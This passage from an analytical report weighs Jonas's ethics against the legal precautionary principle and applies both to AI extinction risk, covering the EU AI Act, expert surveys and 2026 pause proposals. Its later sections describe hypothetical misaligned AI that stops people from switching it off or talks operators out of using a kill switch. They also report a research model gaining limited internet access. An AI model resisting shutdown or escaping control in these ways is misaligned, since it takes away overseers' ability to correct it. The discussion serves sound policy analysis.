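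Jonas would have liked the image, and Spaemann used a similar one in 1987, when he said that we hold the wealth of the world in trust and may live on the interest but not touch the capital. The opinion mentions neither of them. The idea more likely comes from the American lawyer Edith Brown Weiss, who developed it for international law in the 1980s. The judges treated fairness between generations as a guide to interpreting states' existing obligations and did not create a separate obligation to the unborn. An advisory opinion is not binding, so its effect will depend on whether governments and national courts, which answer to people alive today, follow it.

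## The precautionary principle in law

The judges in the German climate case could rely on well-established science. Governments also face dangers that scientists can't yet assess, and for these many have adopted the precautionary principle, a family of legal and policy rules that allow or require protection against serious harm before the science is certain. Writers often trace the principle to Jonas. Dinneen calls it "generally accepted" that Jonas's main work laid its theoretical foundation, and Hava Tirosh-Samuelson, whom Bertrand Guillaume cites, credits Jonas with formulating the principle.

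### The German principle and Jonas's book

The precautionary principle entered West German policy and law before Jonas published *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* in 1979, so the book cannot have been its source. In October 1971 the federal government, the Bundesregierung (1971), published an environmental programme with an introduction by Hans-Dietrich Genscher, then interior minister. He wrote that environmental protection must prevent damage through *Vorsorge* (precaution or provision) and planning, and not only react to it. The programme also said that, as a matter of *Vorsorge* for future generations, people must never use up nature's capacity to absorb pollution. A law on air pollution and noise, in force from April 1974, made precaution a binding aim. In July 1978 the Bundesregierung (1978) told parliament that its environmental policy rested on three principles, listing the *Vorsorgeprinzip*,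 the German name for the precautionary principle, first.

Jonas's book came out the following year, and even his 1972 lecture came after the government's programme. Aronson, in *When I use a word . . . . The Precautionary Principle*, traces the German principle further back, to clean-air legislation of the 1960s and 1970s.

Jonas never used the word *Vorsorgeprinzip* ("precautionary principle"). Guillaume points out that Jonas wrote of *Vorsicht*, which became "caution" in the American edition and *précaution* or *prudence* in the French one. French readers may therefore have seen a closer connection between his work and the principle than there was.

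Dinneen's version of the claim could still be true, because a philosopher can supply the theory for a rule that officials already follow. Whether Jonas did so depends on how much the legal rule resembles his own. He may also have helped the principle spread, since it entered international documents only in 1982, when his book already had many readers, but the timing is weak evidence of influence.

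### What the legal texts require

Under Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992), governments facing "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment may not use the lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. A government can still argue that the measures cost too much for what they achieve, or that they are beyond its capabilities.

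Under the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000), officials must first identify a potentially dangerous effect and evaluate the evidence as completely as they can. If the risk remains too uncertain to determine, politicians decide how much risk is acceptable. They may do nothing, fund research, issue a recommendation or ban the product. Any measure must be proportionate, consistent with earlier ones and open to review. Officials must also compare the costs and benefits of acting with those of not acting, though health takes precedence over economic considerations.

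The Commission also wanted to stop governments from using precaution as a pretext for keeping out foreign goods. In a 1998 ruling on growth hormones in beef, the World Trade Organization's appeal judges had accepted that a risk assessment need not quantify the risk. The European side still lost, because it had not based its ban on an adequate assessment of any kind.

France gave the principle constitutional rank in its Environment Charter of 2005. Article 5 applies when scientifically uncertain damage to the environment could be both serious and irreversible, whereas the Rio Declaration requires only one or the other. Public authorities must then arrange for risk assessments and take provisional, proportionate measures to prevent the damage. A French law of 1995 had required that the cost of such measures be economically acceptable, but Article 5 omits this condition.

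| Text | What triggers action | What follows | Who must prove what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | A threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage | Uncertainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures | Not specified |
| European Commission's communication | A possible danger to health or the environment that a scientific evaluation can't settle | Anything from research to a ban, if proportionate and open to review | Producers, where the law requires approval before sale. Elsewhere usually users or public authorities, with exceptions case by case |
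| French Charter, Article 5 | Possible damage that is both serious and irreversible | Authorities must assess the risk and take provisional, proportionate measures | Not specified |

When nobody knows whether a new product is safe, the burden of proof often decides whether it can be sold. A new chemical stays off the market if its maker has to prove that it is safe, but people can buy it if a regulator has to prove that it isn't. According to EUR-Lex's summary *The precautionary principle*, European consumers normally have to show that a product is dangerous, except for medicines, pesticides and food additives. The Umweltbundesamt's *Precautionary principle* (2021) describes a compromise in German law, in which the authorities need only plausible or serious indications of a risk, and whoever is causing it must then refute them. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2015) reports that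 most experts don't think the principle itself calls for bans or for a reversed burden of proof.

All three texts can apply to dangers far smaller than those Jonas had in mind. A town might invoke precaution against a solvent that could be seeping into its wells, whereas Jonas's rule applies only when human life as a whole is at stake. Jonas and the lawyers agree that uncertainty doesn't excuse inaction. But the legal rules don't follow from his argument, and governments would have good reason to adopt them even if he was wrong about our duty to the idea of Man.

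### A provisional rule and an absolute duty

Guillaume thinks the legal principle differs from Jonas's duty to the future in content and in method. Authorities applying the legal principle take provisional measures against particular risks, weigh them against other interests and adjust them as scientists learn more. Jonas's duty is absolute, and on Guillaume's reading he held that some uncertainty about technology will never go away. Guillaume also complains that the lawyers still assume people can master nature if they manage it carefully enough, the belief that precaution was supposed to correct. He predicts that the legal principle will fail because it is too weak for what is at stake.

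They differ less over uncertainty than this suggests. The European Commission explained that "provisional" refers to the state of the science, not to a time limit. A precautionary ban can stay in force for as long as the evidence is inconclusive and the risk still seems too high, which could be forever.

Jonas and the legal principle differ more sharply over costs. A minister who applies the legal principle may lift a ban because it has become too expensive, but Jonas would not allow that where humanity's existence is at stake. Weighing costs in this way is most dangerous when a catastrophe develops slowly, because each year's exemption for a struggling industry may be proportionate on its own while the damage from all the exemptions accumulates.

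The legal principle does, however, let people correct their mistakes. The American rules on recombinant DNA grew out of a temporary moratorium, and officials relaxed them when the feared germs did not appear. If Congress had banned the research as an absolute duty to the future, reassuring evidence would have had no obvious bearing on the ban. Guillaume himself concedes that Jonas achieves his firmness through a method that is hard to combine with democratic procedures.

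Protection of the ozone layer, which the Commission lists among the policies inspired by precaution, also challenges Guillaume's prediction. In Montreal in 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals suspected of destroying ozone, while scientists were still arguing about what had caused the hole over Antarctica. In 1990, with better evidence, governments agreed to phase the chemicals out. Revisable measures thus worked against a threat to the whole planet, though ozone was an easier case than climate change because only a few companies made CFCs and they soon had substitutes to sell.

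A government could also apply both rules, each to different dangers. It could revise its limits on pesticides every few years and still refuse to permit any project with a substantial chance of ending human life, whatever its benefits. Jonas's rule would then seldom apply, and officials would spend most of their time on risks he said little about.

### Warnings that came early and action that came late

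The best-known evidence for precaution is the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a collection of case histories covering 14 hazards. The first reports of radiation injuries date from 1896. The first clear and credible warning about asbestos came in 1898, but Britain did not completely ban the material until 1999. The warning about CFCs came in 1974, thirteen years before the Montreal Protocol.

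The agency's explanation for such delays resembles Jonas's account of slow catastrophe. The costs of prevention are usually tangible and soon fall on identifiable people, while the costs of doing nothing are less tangible, arrive later and fall on more people. A second volume appeared in 2013, and PreventionWeb's summary of it also attributes delays to companies that hid or ignored evidence of danger and to scientists who played it down, at times under pressure from vested interests. Five of the new case histories, however, show the benefits of responding quickly.

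These histories show that ignoring a warning can be disastrous, but not how often warnings are right, because the editors mostly chose hazards that had turned out to be real. Doctors couldn't learn how often chest pain means a heart attack by studying only heart attack patients. For the 2001 volume, the editors asked industry representatives for examples of needless precaution but found no suitable ones. The European Environment Agency acknowledged the gap and included a study of false alarms in the second volume.

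### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

For *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm or an example of over-regulation. They found these by searching the literature and interviewing experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They checked each case against reviews by international bodies such as the World Health Organization. If there were none, they used reviews by national agencies, and if there were none of those either, they used journal articles.

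A case counted as a genuine false alarm only if a government had taken measures against the suspected risk and later evidence showed with "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the risk did not exist. Four cases met both conditions.

| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The evidence is still uncertain or disputed | 32 |
| The risk was real | 28 |
| Governments never regulated it | 11 |
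| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

One genuine false alarm was a 1977 American rule requiring warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, which had caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later concluded that the mechanism appears to be irrelevant to humans. The others were the delay in approving irradiated food, a mass vaccination against swine flu, and a decision to plant extra corn in 1971 because officials expected a crop disease to be as devastating as it had been the year before.

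Critics of precaution have listed acid rain, global warming, and second-hand smoke as a cause of lung cancer among their examples of false alarms. This is embarrassing for the critics, since they presumably chose their most persuasive examples. But Hansen and Tickner conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with neglected dangers, which is more than their method can show. Most of the cases they reviewed came from a handful of books, so the list is not a sample of everything that governments have regulated, and they did not count neglected dangers in a comparable way.

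Hansen and Tickner's definition of a false alarm also leaves out much of the harm that excessive caution can do. After a small study in 1998 suggested a link between autism and the vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella, many British parents refused it. Larger studies found no link. Hansen and Tickner list this as an alarm that governments never regulated, not as a false alarm, because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine. A rule that is far too strict for a small but real risk doesn't count as a false alarm either.

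Showing that something is harmless is also much harder than showing that a doubt remains. Hansen and Tickner note that the international agency that classifies causes of cancer had listed only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. By that standard, many false alarms will remain undecided indefinitely. Some of the other verdicts are debatable too. Hansen and Tickner class monosodium glutamate, a common flavoring, as a real risk, although American regulators consider it generally safe. They admit that other researchers might sort the cases differently, and they published the whole list so that anyone can try.

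### The swine flu vaccinations of 1976

In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one died. The strain resembled the virus of 1918, which had killed at least 40 million people. Several theories of the time suggested that a pandemic was due, and every previous new strain known had caused a major epidemic. President Gerald Ford asked leading experts for advice, and they voted unanimously to vaccinate the whole population. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," Ford said later.

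About 40 million Americans received the vaccine. By mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, and six of the patients had died. The disease struck one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The government suspended the programme, and the pandemic never came. Hansen and Tickner put the direct cost at over $100 million, and lawsuits probably cost about as much again.

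Cass Sunstein's objection that precautions carry dangers applies here, since the precaution itself caused the harm. But this doesn't show that Ford decided badly. At the rates just given, and if about one patient in eighteen died, vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have caused roughly 60 to 110 deaths. The 1957 pandemic had killed about 70,000 Americans. Even if the vaccine had prevented only half that many deaths in a new pandemic, vaccinating everyone would have prevented more deaths than it caused, on average, as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about three in a thousand. Ford's advisers didn't know about the side effect, but they had good reason to think the chance of a pandemic was much higher than that.

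Their mistake was to give too little attention to the alternatives. One member of an advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. The head of the Center for Disease Control thought that distribution would then take too long, a serious worry after 1957, when only half the doses had reached anyone. But according to the minutes, the committee never really discussed the proposal. Meanwhile, researchers in England had injected six volunteers with the virus, and only four developed symptoms, all minor. Storing the vaccine would also have been a precaution, and much easier to reverse than vaccinating 40 million people.

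### The EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates artificial intelligence mainly according to its use. Some of its rules are strongly precautionary. Since February 2025 it has banned several uses, such as inferring employees' emotions at work for anything other than medical or safety reasons. To stop a banned use, a regulator doesn't have to show that it has harmed anyone.

For uses that the Act calls high-risk, such as software that ranks job applicants, the company bears the burden of proof. It must test the system, document how it works and show that it meets the requirements before selling it, though for most of these uses the company does the assessment itself.

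The Act also places a burden of proof on the makers of the largest general-purpose models. If a developer uses more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train a model, the law presumes that the model could pose risks to society as a whole. The developer must then evaluate and reduce those risks unless it persuades the Commission that the model is an exception. The amount of computation is only a rough sign of danger, but regulators can measure it before any harm occurs.

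In other respects the Act balances risks against benefits. It defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, so a remote possibility of disaster has no automatic priority. Companies must reduce the dangers of a high-risk system to an acceptable level but need not eliminate them. When the Commission considers adding a use to the high-risk list, it must take into account the size and likelihood of the benefits. The Act exempts military systems and systems developed solely for scientific research. Jonas would have objected to the exemption for research, since he held that modern scientists act on the world in the course of studying it.

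The duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them when it took effect on 27 July, less than a week before they were due (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules for uses such as hiring, education and credit will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. The amendment also banned apps that make fake nude images of people, and that ban began to apply in December 2026.

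The Commission had proposed the delay because the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were not ready. That is a reasonable concern, since companies can't easily meet requirements that nobody has spelled out. Under the amended Act, companies can go on selling hiring software, subject to older laws on privacy and discrimination, while job applicants wait for the new safeguards. Approval rules for medicines instead make patients wait for a new drug until the evidence for it is ready. Jonas's 1987 proposal to forbid technologies with possibly irreversible effects until parliament expressly allowed them would have worked the same way.

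## Warnings of human extinction from AI

Some AI developers think that a future system could kill everyone. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two leading AI companies, signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Nobody could put extinction right afterwards, whereas job applicants whom a program has treated unfairly can complain, sue and campaign for a better law. If the danger is real, it is the kind for which Jonas proposed the priority of the bad forecast.

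In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025) reduce the warning to two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that if they do, they will destroy humanity. The usual argument for the second premise is that engineers train a system to pursue a goal but can't yet be sure which goal it has learned or how it will pursue it, so it could destroy humanity without hating people. A machine built to make toothpicks, for example, might cut down every tree on earth. If a system were "misaligned", meaning that its aims didn't match those of its makers, and much cleverer than people, it would have a reason to stop them from switching it off, because it couldn't pursue its goal while off.

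### A defense of a halt

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. More than 30,000 people had signed by mid-June. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. He wrote in *Time* magazine that if anyone built a superhuman AI under present conditions, the likely result was that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He thought that making such a system safe could take thirty years or more, and that people who got it wrong the first time would not be alive to learn from the mistake. He wanted an indefinite worldwide halt, with governments shutting down the largest computer clusters, tracking the chips, and if necessary destroying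 a forbidden data center from the air.

Henriques (2025), in *Entre a destruição e a redenção*, defends Yudkowsky with Jonas's heuristics of fear. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. The effects of what we do must leave genuine human life possible. Henriques takes this as an axiom, though he thinks anyone who has looked after a child already feels its force.
2. Before adopting a powerful technology, we must work out its possible long-term effects and let ourselves fear the bad ones.
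3. When we then decide, the bad forecast takes priority over the good one.
4. There is a real possibility that AI will destroy humanity.
5. We should therefore stop developing it until we have enough evidence to dismiss the bad forecasts.

Henriques compares the two possible mistakes. If the critics of AI are right and nobody stops developing it, we and our children will die, whereas if the enthusiasts are right and we stop anyway, he thinks we lose only some technical progress and commercial competition. He concludes that it is wrong to treat "technophobes" and "technophiles" as equal and opposite extremes, because the technophobes have much the better argument.

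Yudkowsky hardly needs Jonas's rule to argue for stopping AI development. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, reports that Yudkowsky puts the chance of extinction above 95 percent, and anyone who believed that would want to stop development under any decision rule. Jonas's rule matters to people who think the chance is 1 or 5 percent and the benefits are likely. Henriques has to persuade these people, since he says he isn't competent to defend Yudkowsky's forecast on technical grounds and relies on the mere possibility of disaster.

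However, Jonas wanted the bad forecast to be well-grounded and not merely possible, so the fourth step needs evidence that Henriques doesn't supply. The fifth step is stricter than it looks, because researchers may never be able to dismiss every bad forecast about a machine nobody has built. The comparison of mistakes also assumes that stopping is safe.

Henriques doubts that anyone will stop. He quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who observed that if one company or country slows down, another will speed up, and that people then treat the race as inevitable and use this to justify going faster. Jonas described the same momentum but thought it was a reason to be careful at the beginning.

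Other writers who apply Jonas to AI claim less. Pires and Ortigara, in *O fogo de Prometeu*, combine him with the German sociologist Ulrich Beck, who studied how modern societies produce their own dangers. They want ethical and legal responsibility to guide the development of AI, and discuss risk in general rather than extinction. Moreta Reyes lists misaligned AI next to nuclear war and engineered pandemics. Since nobody can predict the distant future, he prefers measures that would do good however things turn out, such as closer international cooperation. None of these writers applies the conditions of Jonas's rule one at a time, so the application that follows is this report's own.

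### Whether the danger is well-grounded

In a 2022 survey that Henriques cites, AI researchers gave a median estimate of 10 percent for the chance that people would fail to control advanced AI and that this would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). One group answered the same question, and the median was again 10 percent. Another group estimated the chance of extinction or such a loss of power from AI advances of any kind, and the median was 5 percent.

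Those answers are inconsistent, because extinction through loss of control can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Different people answered each question, which could explain the difference, but the 2022 survey had produced the same pattern. Many respondents evidently had no settled estimate, and mentioning a loss of control made the disaster easier to imagine.

Forecasters with a good record are less worried. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, describes a 2022 tournament in which the median "superforecaster" put the chance that AI would cause extinction by 2100 at 0.38 percent, while the median AI specialist put it at 3 percent. The two groups exchanged arguments for months, but their estimates hardly converged. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate, which Torres also reports, is about 1 in 10. All these surveys and forecasts predate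 the AI systems of 2026.

To help identify the source of such disagreements, Cappelen and colleagues describe four "survival stories". In each story, one of the two premises is false.

- Scientific barriers prevent AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research.
- AI becomes extremely powerful, but its goals keep it from destroying us.
- Some powerful systems do have destructive goals, but we can reliably detect and disable them.

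Humanity dies out only if all four survival stories fail. As an invented example, suppose a pessimist gives each story a 40 percent chance of coming true if the ones before it have failed. The chance of extinction is then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 13 percent. An optimist who gives each story a 70 percent chance gets 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or about 0.8 percent. They differ moderately about each story, but the pessimist's estimate of extinction risk is sixteen times as high.

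Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, finds Cappelen and colleagues' approach refreshing. People usually assume that humanity will survive and ask what could go wrong, whereas Cappelen and colleagues assume that powerful AI will destroy us and ask what could save us. She thinks this divides the possibilities better and so leads to better-justified probabilities. The starting assumption affects who has to do the explaining, though it shouldn't affect the total, since the chances of survival and doom must add up to one. Under Jonas's rule, too, the optimist has to explain what would prevent the disaster.

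Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) think that the academic literature doesn't justify warnings of human extinction from AI. They searched two large databases in September 2024 and reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on AI and existential risk. They found that many of the papers measured AI against human beings and then moved, with little argument, to machines that are conscious or have a will of their own. Hardly any discussed the chips, money, energy and politics that AI depends on. Many gave probabilities and dates, which Bareis and colleagues criticize for making guesses look objective. One paper, for example, put the chance of human-level AI within a few years at 5 percent and assumed that it would be an existential risk as soon as it existed. They conclude that the futures described in these papers are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that politicians must treat as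 a priority.

The complaint about numbers is fair, as the surveys show. The complaint about consciousness is less damaging, because the warning doesn't require machines to be conscious. A chess program beats people without wanting anything the way they do, and Henriques points out that Yudkowsky's argument requires only a machine that acts intelligently. Some of the papers that Bareis and colleagues reviewed also argue that physical and economic limits must slow the growth of AI. They may eventually, but AI has advanced very quickly since Bareis and colleagues searched for papers. The danger could also be real even if the literature is full of bad arguments for it.

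Physicists could answer fears about the Large Hadron Collider by pointing to the long record of cosmic rays, but nobody has a comparable record for machines that are better than people at nearly everything. There is also some small-scale evidence of what the warnings describe. In *#Verantwortungslücke 6*, Zehnder (2026) reported in September that AI systems had recently carried out attacks so sophisticated that experts feared the systems could attack important infrastructure on their own within a year. Later that month, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

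These incidents show that companies don't fully control the systems they already have, but not that a more powerful system would try to kill everyone or would succeed. Still, the danger now resembles known cases and has a mechanism that experts take seriously, which is about as much as anyone can ask of a forecast about something new. Although nobody knows whether the probability is 0.4 percent or 40 percent, the danger seems well-grounded enough for Jonas's rule to apply.

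### Whether the warnings crowd out other dangers

Films may have made extinction by AI seem more likely than it is. In *On Artificial Superintelligence and the Problem of Charismatic Extinction Threats*, Agar and Vilaça (2025) say they think a danger can have charisma, a term the sociologist Max Weber used for leaders whom people treat as having extraordinary powers. Their main example is Skynet, the computer that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films. Conservationists face the same problem with animals, since people care much more about the Siberian tiger than about the endangered sandy blind mole-rat.

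Agar and Vilaça use the psychologist Elke Weber's idea that people have a "finite pool of worry". If we worry more about Skynet, we will worry less about something else, and they fear that we will neglect climate change, which has little charisma. They distinguish good reasons for worrying more, such as a study showing that a deadly fungus had begun to infect mice, from bad ones, such as a popular television series about such a fungus.

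This warning is useful to anyone who follows Jonas. He asked people to make distant harms vivid, and a film can make a harm vivid even if it will never happen. But Agar and Vilaça concede that artificial superintelligence is possible and perhaps imminent, and they don't estimate how likely it is to cause extinction. Without an estimate, they can show that films influence how much people worry, but not that people worry too much. Americans in the ranking exercise by Coleman and colleagues gave preventing extinction a low rank, which does not suggest an obsession.

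In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI does now, such as reproducing prejudice in decisions about people, as critics often say. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, they showed people news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasized its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they saw, participants worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

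Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are good evidence against the simplest version of the distraction claim, since people seem able to worry about two dangers from the same technology. But reading a few headlines is different from seeing years of news coverage. The experiments also compared risks from AI only with each other, so they don't show whether people who worry about AI worry less about the climate.

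The experiments also don't measure how politicians spend their time. Bareis and colleagues note that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in 2023, and that critics said a California bill on catastrophic harm steered lawmakers away from present problems. Committees have limited time, so working on one bill leaves less for others. But the EU's AI Act covers both hiring software and the largest models, so lawmakers can address both kinds of harm if they want to.

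### What the gain is for

Jonas accepted grave risks only to avert disaster. Most of the benefits that AI companies promise are improvements, such as faster economic growth, cheaper software and less tedious work, which by his standard could never justify a well-grounded risk of extinction.

The medical benefits of AI are harder to dismiss, since cancer kills about ten million people a year and an AI that helped to cure it would avert a great evil. But cancer does not threaten humanity's existence, and Jonas's axiom forbids staking everyone's life to save even a very large number of people. A patient with an incurable tumor could reasonably find this cruel. Jonas would presumably ask whether researchers could find cures with less powerful systems designed only for biology, and in many cases they probably could.

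The strongest argument for going ahead with AI is that it might protect humanity from other existential risks, for instance by detecting an engineered virus before it spreads. Moreta Reyes cites Ord's estimate that the chance of an existential catastrophe this century, from all causes, is about 1 in 6. If the chance from AI is 1 in 10, the chance from all other causes is about 7 percent. By this rough calculation from Ord's figures, even an AI that eliminated every other existential risk would add more risk than it removed.

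Delaying AI by ten years is different from giving it up forever. If the other dangers are spread evenly over the century, the delay would add about 0.7 percentage points of risk compared with immediately building an AI that removed them all. That would be worth it if researchers used the time to lower the risk from AI by more than that, say from 10 percent to 9, but not if they learned nothing. Ord's numbers are guesses, but the calculation shows that the case for a delay depends heavily on what people do in the meantime.

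### Whether anyone could correct a mistake

So far, engineers have usually been able to switch off an AI system that misbehaves, find out what went wrong and try again. Aircraft became safe in much the same way. Yudkowsky argues that this method works only while the AI is too weak to prevent it, and that lessons from weak systems may not apply to strong ones.

Some American politicians want to guarantee that people can always intervene. According to Zehnder, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have introduced a "Kill Switch Act" in the House of Representatives that would require companies to be able to slow, pause or shut down their models. John Kennedy, a Republican, plans a similar bill in the Senate. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and left Google in 2023 to warn about AI, thinks a switch would be useless. He told CNN that a superintelligent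 AI would be persuasive enough to talk the people in charge of the switch out of using it.

Hinton said that AI is already about as persuasive as people are, and *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI did better than debate champions. But winning a debate is easier than persuading a trained operator to disobey a standing order. Engineers can also build a switch that works automatically, as a fuse does. Such a switch can't be persuaded, although a clever enough system might find a way around it. So a switch is worth having, but it doesn't prove that later mistakes will be correctable.

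A decision to pause AI development is much easier to reverse than a decision to build a powerful model. A government can lift a moratorium quickly, but nobody can recall a model once copies of it are on computers all over the world. Jonas's preference for restraint is strongest in this case, at least if the pause does no lasting damage of its own.

### Who would have to stop, and what stopping risks

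Jonas addressed his imperative to governments and whole industries. A single company can do little about the danger from AI, because if it stops developing the technology, its rivals will take its customers and engineers and build the dangerous system anyway.

The material limits that Bareis and colleagues accuse others of ignoring would make an international limit on AI easier to enforce. Training the largest models takes enormous numbers of specialized chips, which come from a few manufacturers and fill buildings that use as much electricity as a town. That makes AI more like the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer, which only a few companies made, than like carbon dioxide, which everyone emits. But the United States and China would both have to agree, and the ozone treaty didn't require either country to give up what it regarded as a military advantage. Engineers also keep finding ways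 to train equally good models with less computing power, so a limit on chips would become less effective every year.

Commenting on the 2023 letter, Esprit's *Réparer le navire en haute mer* (2023) objected that a moratorium would avoid some risks by increasing others. Nobody could be sure that training had stopped, so companies or governments might continue in secret, where outsiders could no longer see what they were building. It added that present systems have dangers too, and that delaying more intelligent ones might be riskier than improving them. The worry about secrecy is serious, and a halt could work only if inspectors were able to check data centers. The argument against delay has become weaker, since the much more intelligent systems of 2026 have brought new dangers.

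Enforcing a halt could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky was willing to bomb a data center that broke the rules, and if it belonged to a country with nuclear weapons, the attack might start a nuclear war, which Jonas also feared. Henriques remarks that the risks from AI and nuclear weapons go together, but he doesn't consider that the remedy he defends could start a nuclear war while preventing an AI catastrophe. New Humanist raises the more general question of whether dreading the machine might make us worse than what we fear. It mentions that the investor Peter Thiel, an early critic of regulation driven by fear, has put money into AI companies.

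Jonas held that a statesman may not use means that could annihilate humanity, even to save his own country. American politicians and executives often say that the United States must build powerful AI before China does, but by Jonas's principle, neither country may race merely to avoid defeat if the race carries a well-grounded risk of extinction. The same reasoning counts against enforcing a halt by a method that could start a nuclear war.

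Jonas's text doesn't settle what a careful AI developer should do when a careless one will continue regardless. Continuing might then make extinction less likely, and Jonas never considered someone who risks humanity's existence in order to protect it. Under the extension of his rule suggested earlier, which is to choose the smallest chance of ruin, the answer depends on whether the careful developer's continuing or stopping carries the lower risk.

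Suppose a careful company would build a system with a 5 percent chance of causing extinction, and its careless rival would build one with a 10 percent chance. If both continue, each is equally likely to finish its system first, so the risk is 7.5 percent. If the careful company stops, the risk rises to 10 percent, unless its example leads to an agreement that lowers the risk to 1 percent. Stopping is therefore safer if the chance of an agreement is higher than about 28 percent. These numbers are invented, and a real company would have to guess at all of them.

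A company would probably guess in its own favor. Every company can believe that it is the careful one, and if they all reason this way, they will all continue and each will feel that it is acting responsibly. An outsider should therefore ask a company that uses this argument what it has done to make an agreement more likely.

### The proposals of 2026

By that test, some people in the industry began to do better in 2026. On July 28, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. The signatories requested the ability to slow down. If inspectors and monitoring methods already exist when a danger becomes clear, governments can act on it without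 first having to set them up.

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown and a temporary moratorium on training the next generation of models. Zehnder reports that Amodei was worried about systems able to design their own successors, which might then escape human control. Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him, but President Trump loudly opposed slowing down.

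OpenAI then paused by itself, stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it now trains these models without live internet access and can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. It also requires "safety cases", which are evidence-based arguments that a system is safe, and reviews a model before staff may use it and again before release. The pause resembles the moratorium on recombinant DNA, but biologists in general observed that moratorium and worked out the new rules together, whereas OpenAI set its own conditions for resuming.

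Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause but wants a law that would require companies to assess risks, admit outside testers and have evaluators working inside their laboratories. The government could block dangerous training, and companies would have to wait, perhaps for 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

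These plans differ most in what happens when nobody knows whether a system is safe, and so in who bears the burden of proof. The assignments in the last column are partly interpretation, because the plans don't always state them explicitly.

| Proposal | What stops | Who has to prove what |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's halt, as Henriques defends it | All training of the most powerful systems, indefinitely | Developers must rule out disaster |
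| *Pacing the Frontier* | Nothing yet | Nobody yet. Whoever later wants to slow development will have to make the case |
| OpenAI's pause and new rules | One company's most capable models, for eleven days | Developers must make a case for safety to their own company |
| Amodei's plan | Training that the government blocks, and the use of much stronger models during the wait | Developers must assess the risk, but the government needs a reason to block training. Nobody has to prove anything to start the wait |
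| Jonas's proposal of 1987 | Any new technology with possibly irreversible effects | Its supporters must persuade parliament to allow it |

Of the four plans, only the halt that Henriques defends comes close to meeting the strict form of Jonas's rule. The other three let companies keep developing AI while extinction remains a well-grounded possibility. But a halt is also the hardest plan to enforce, and enforcing it by war could break the same rule.

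Amodei's waiting period would restrain developers without anyone first having to show that a model is dangerous. But it would end after two or three months whether or not anyone had shown that the model was safe. Testers can find many faults in that time, but they are unlikely to solve a problem for which Yudkowsky allowed thirty years. A stricter version, closer to Jonas's view, would keep the restriction in place until an independent body had accepted the developer's evidence of safety.

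That body would have to be independent of the companies. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would shape the law to suit themselves. *Esprit* had similarly found it frightening that some signatories of the 2023 letter might one day be in charge of AI. An executive who asks for regulation may well want to burden smaller rivals. That is a reason to have somebody else judge his safety case, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary.

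## AI that changes human life without ending it

An AI system that won't kill anyone may still change human life in a way that Jonas's imperative forbids. Suppose that in a hundred years everyone is healthy, rich and safe, and most people are content. AI systems run the companies, courts and ministries because they do it better than people did, and nothing of public importance depends on what any human decides.

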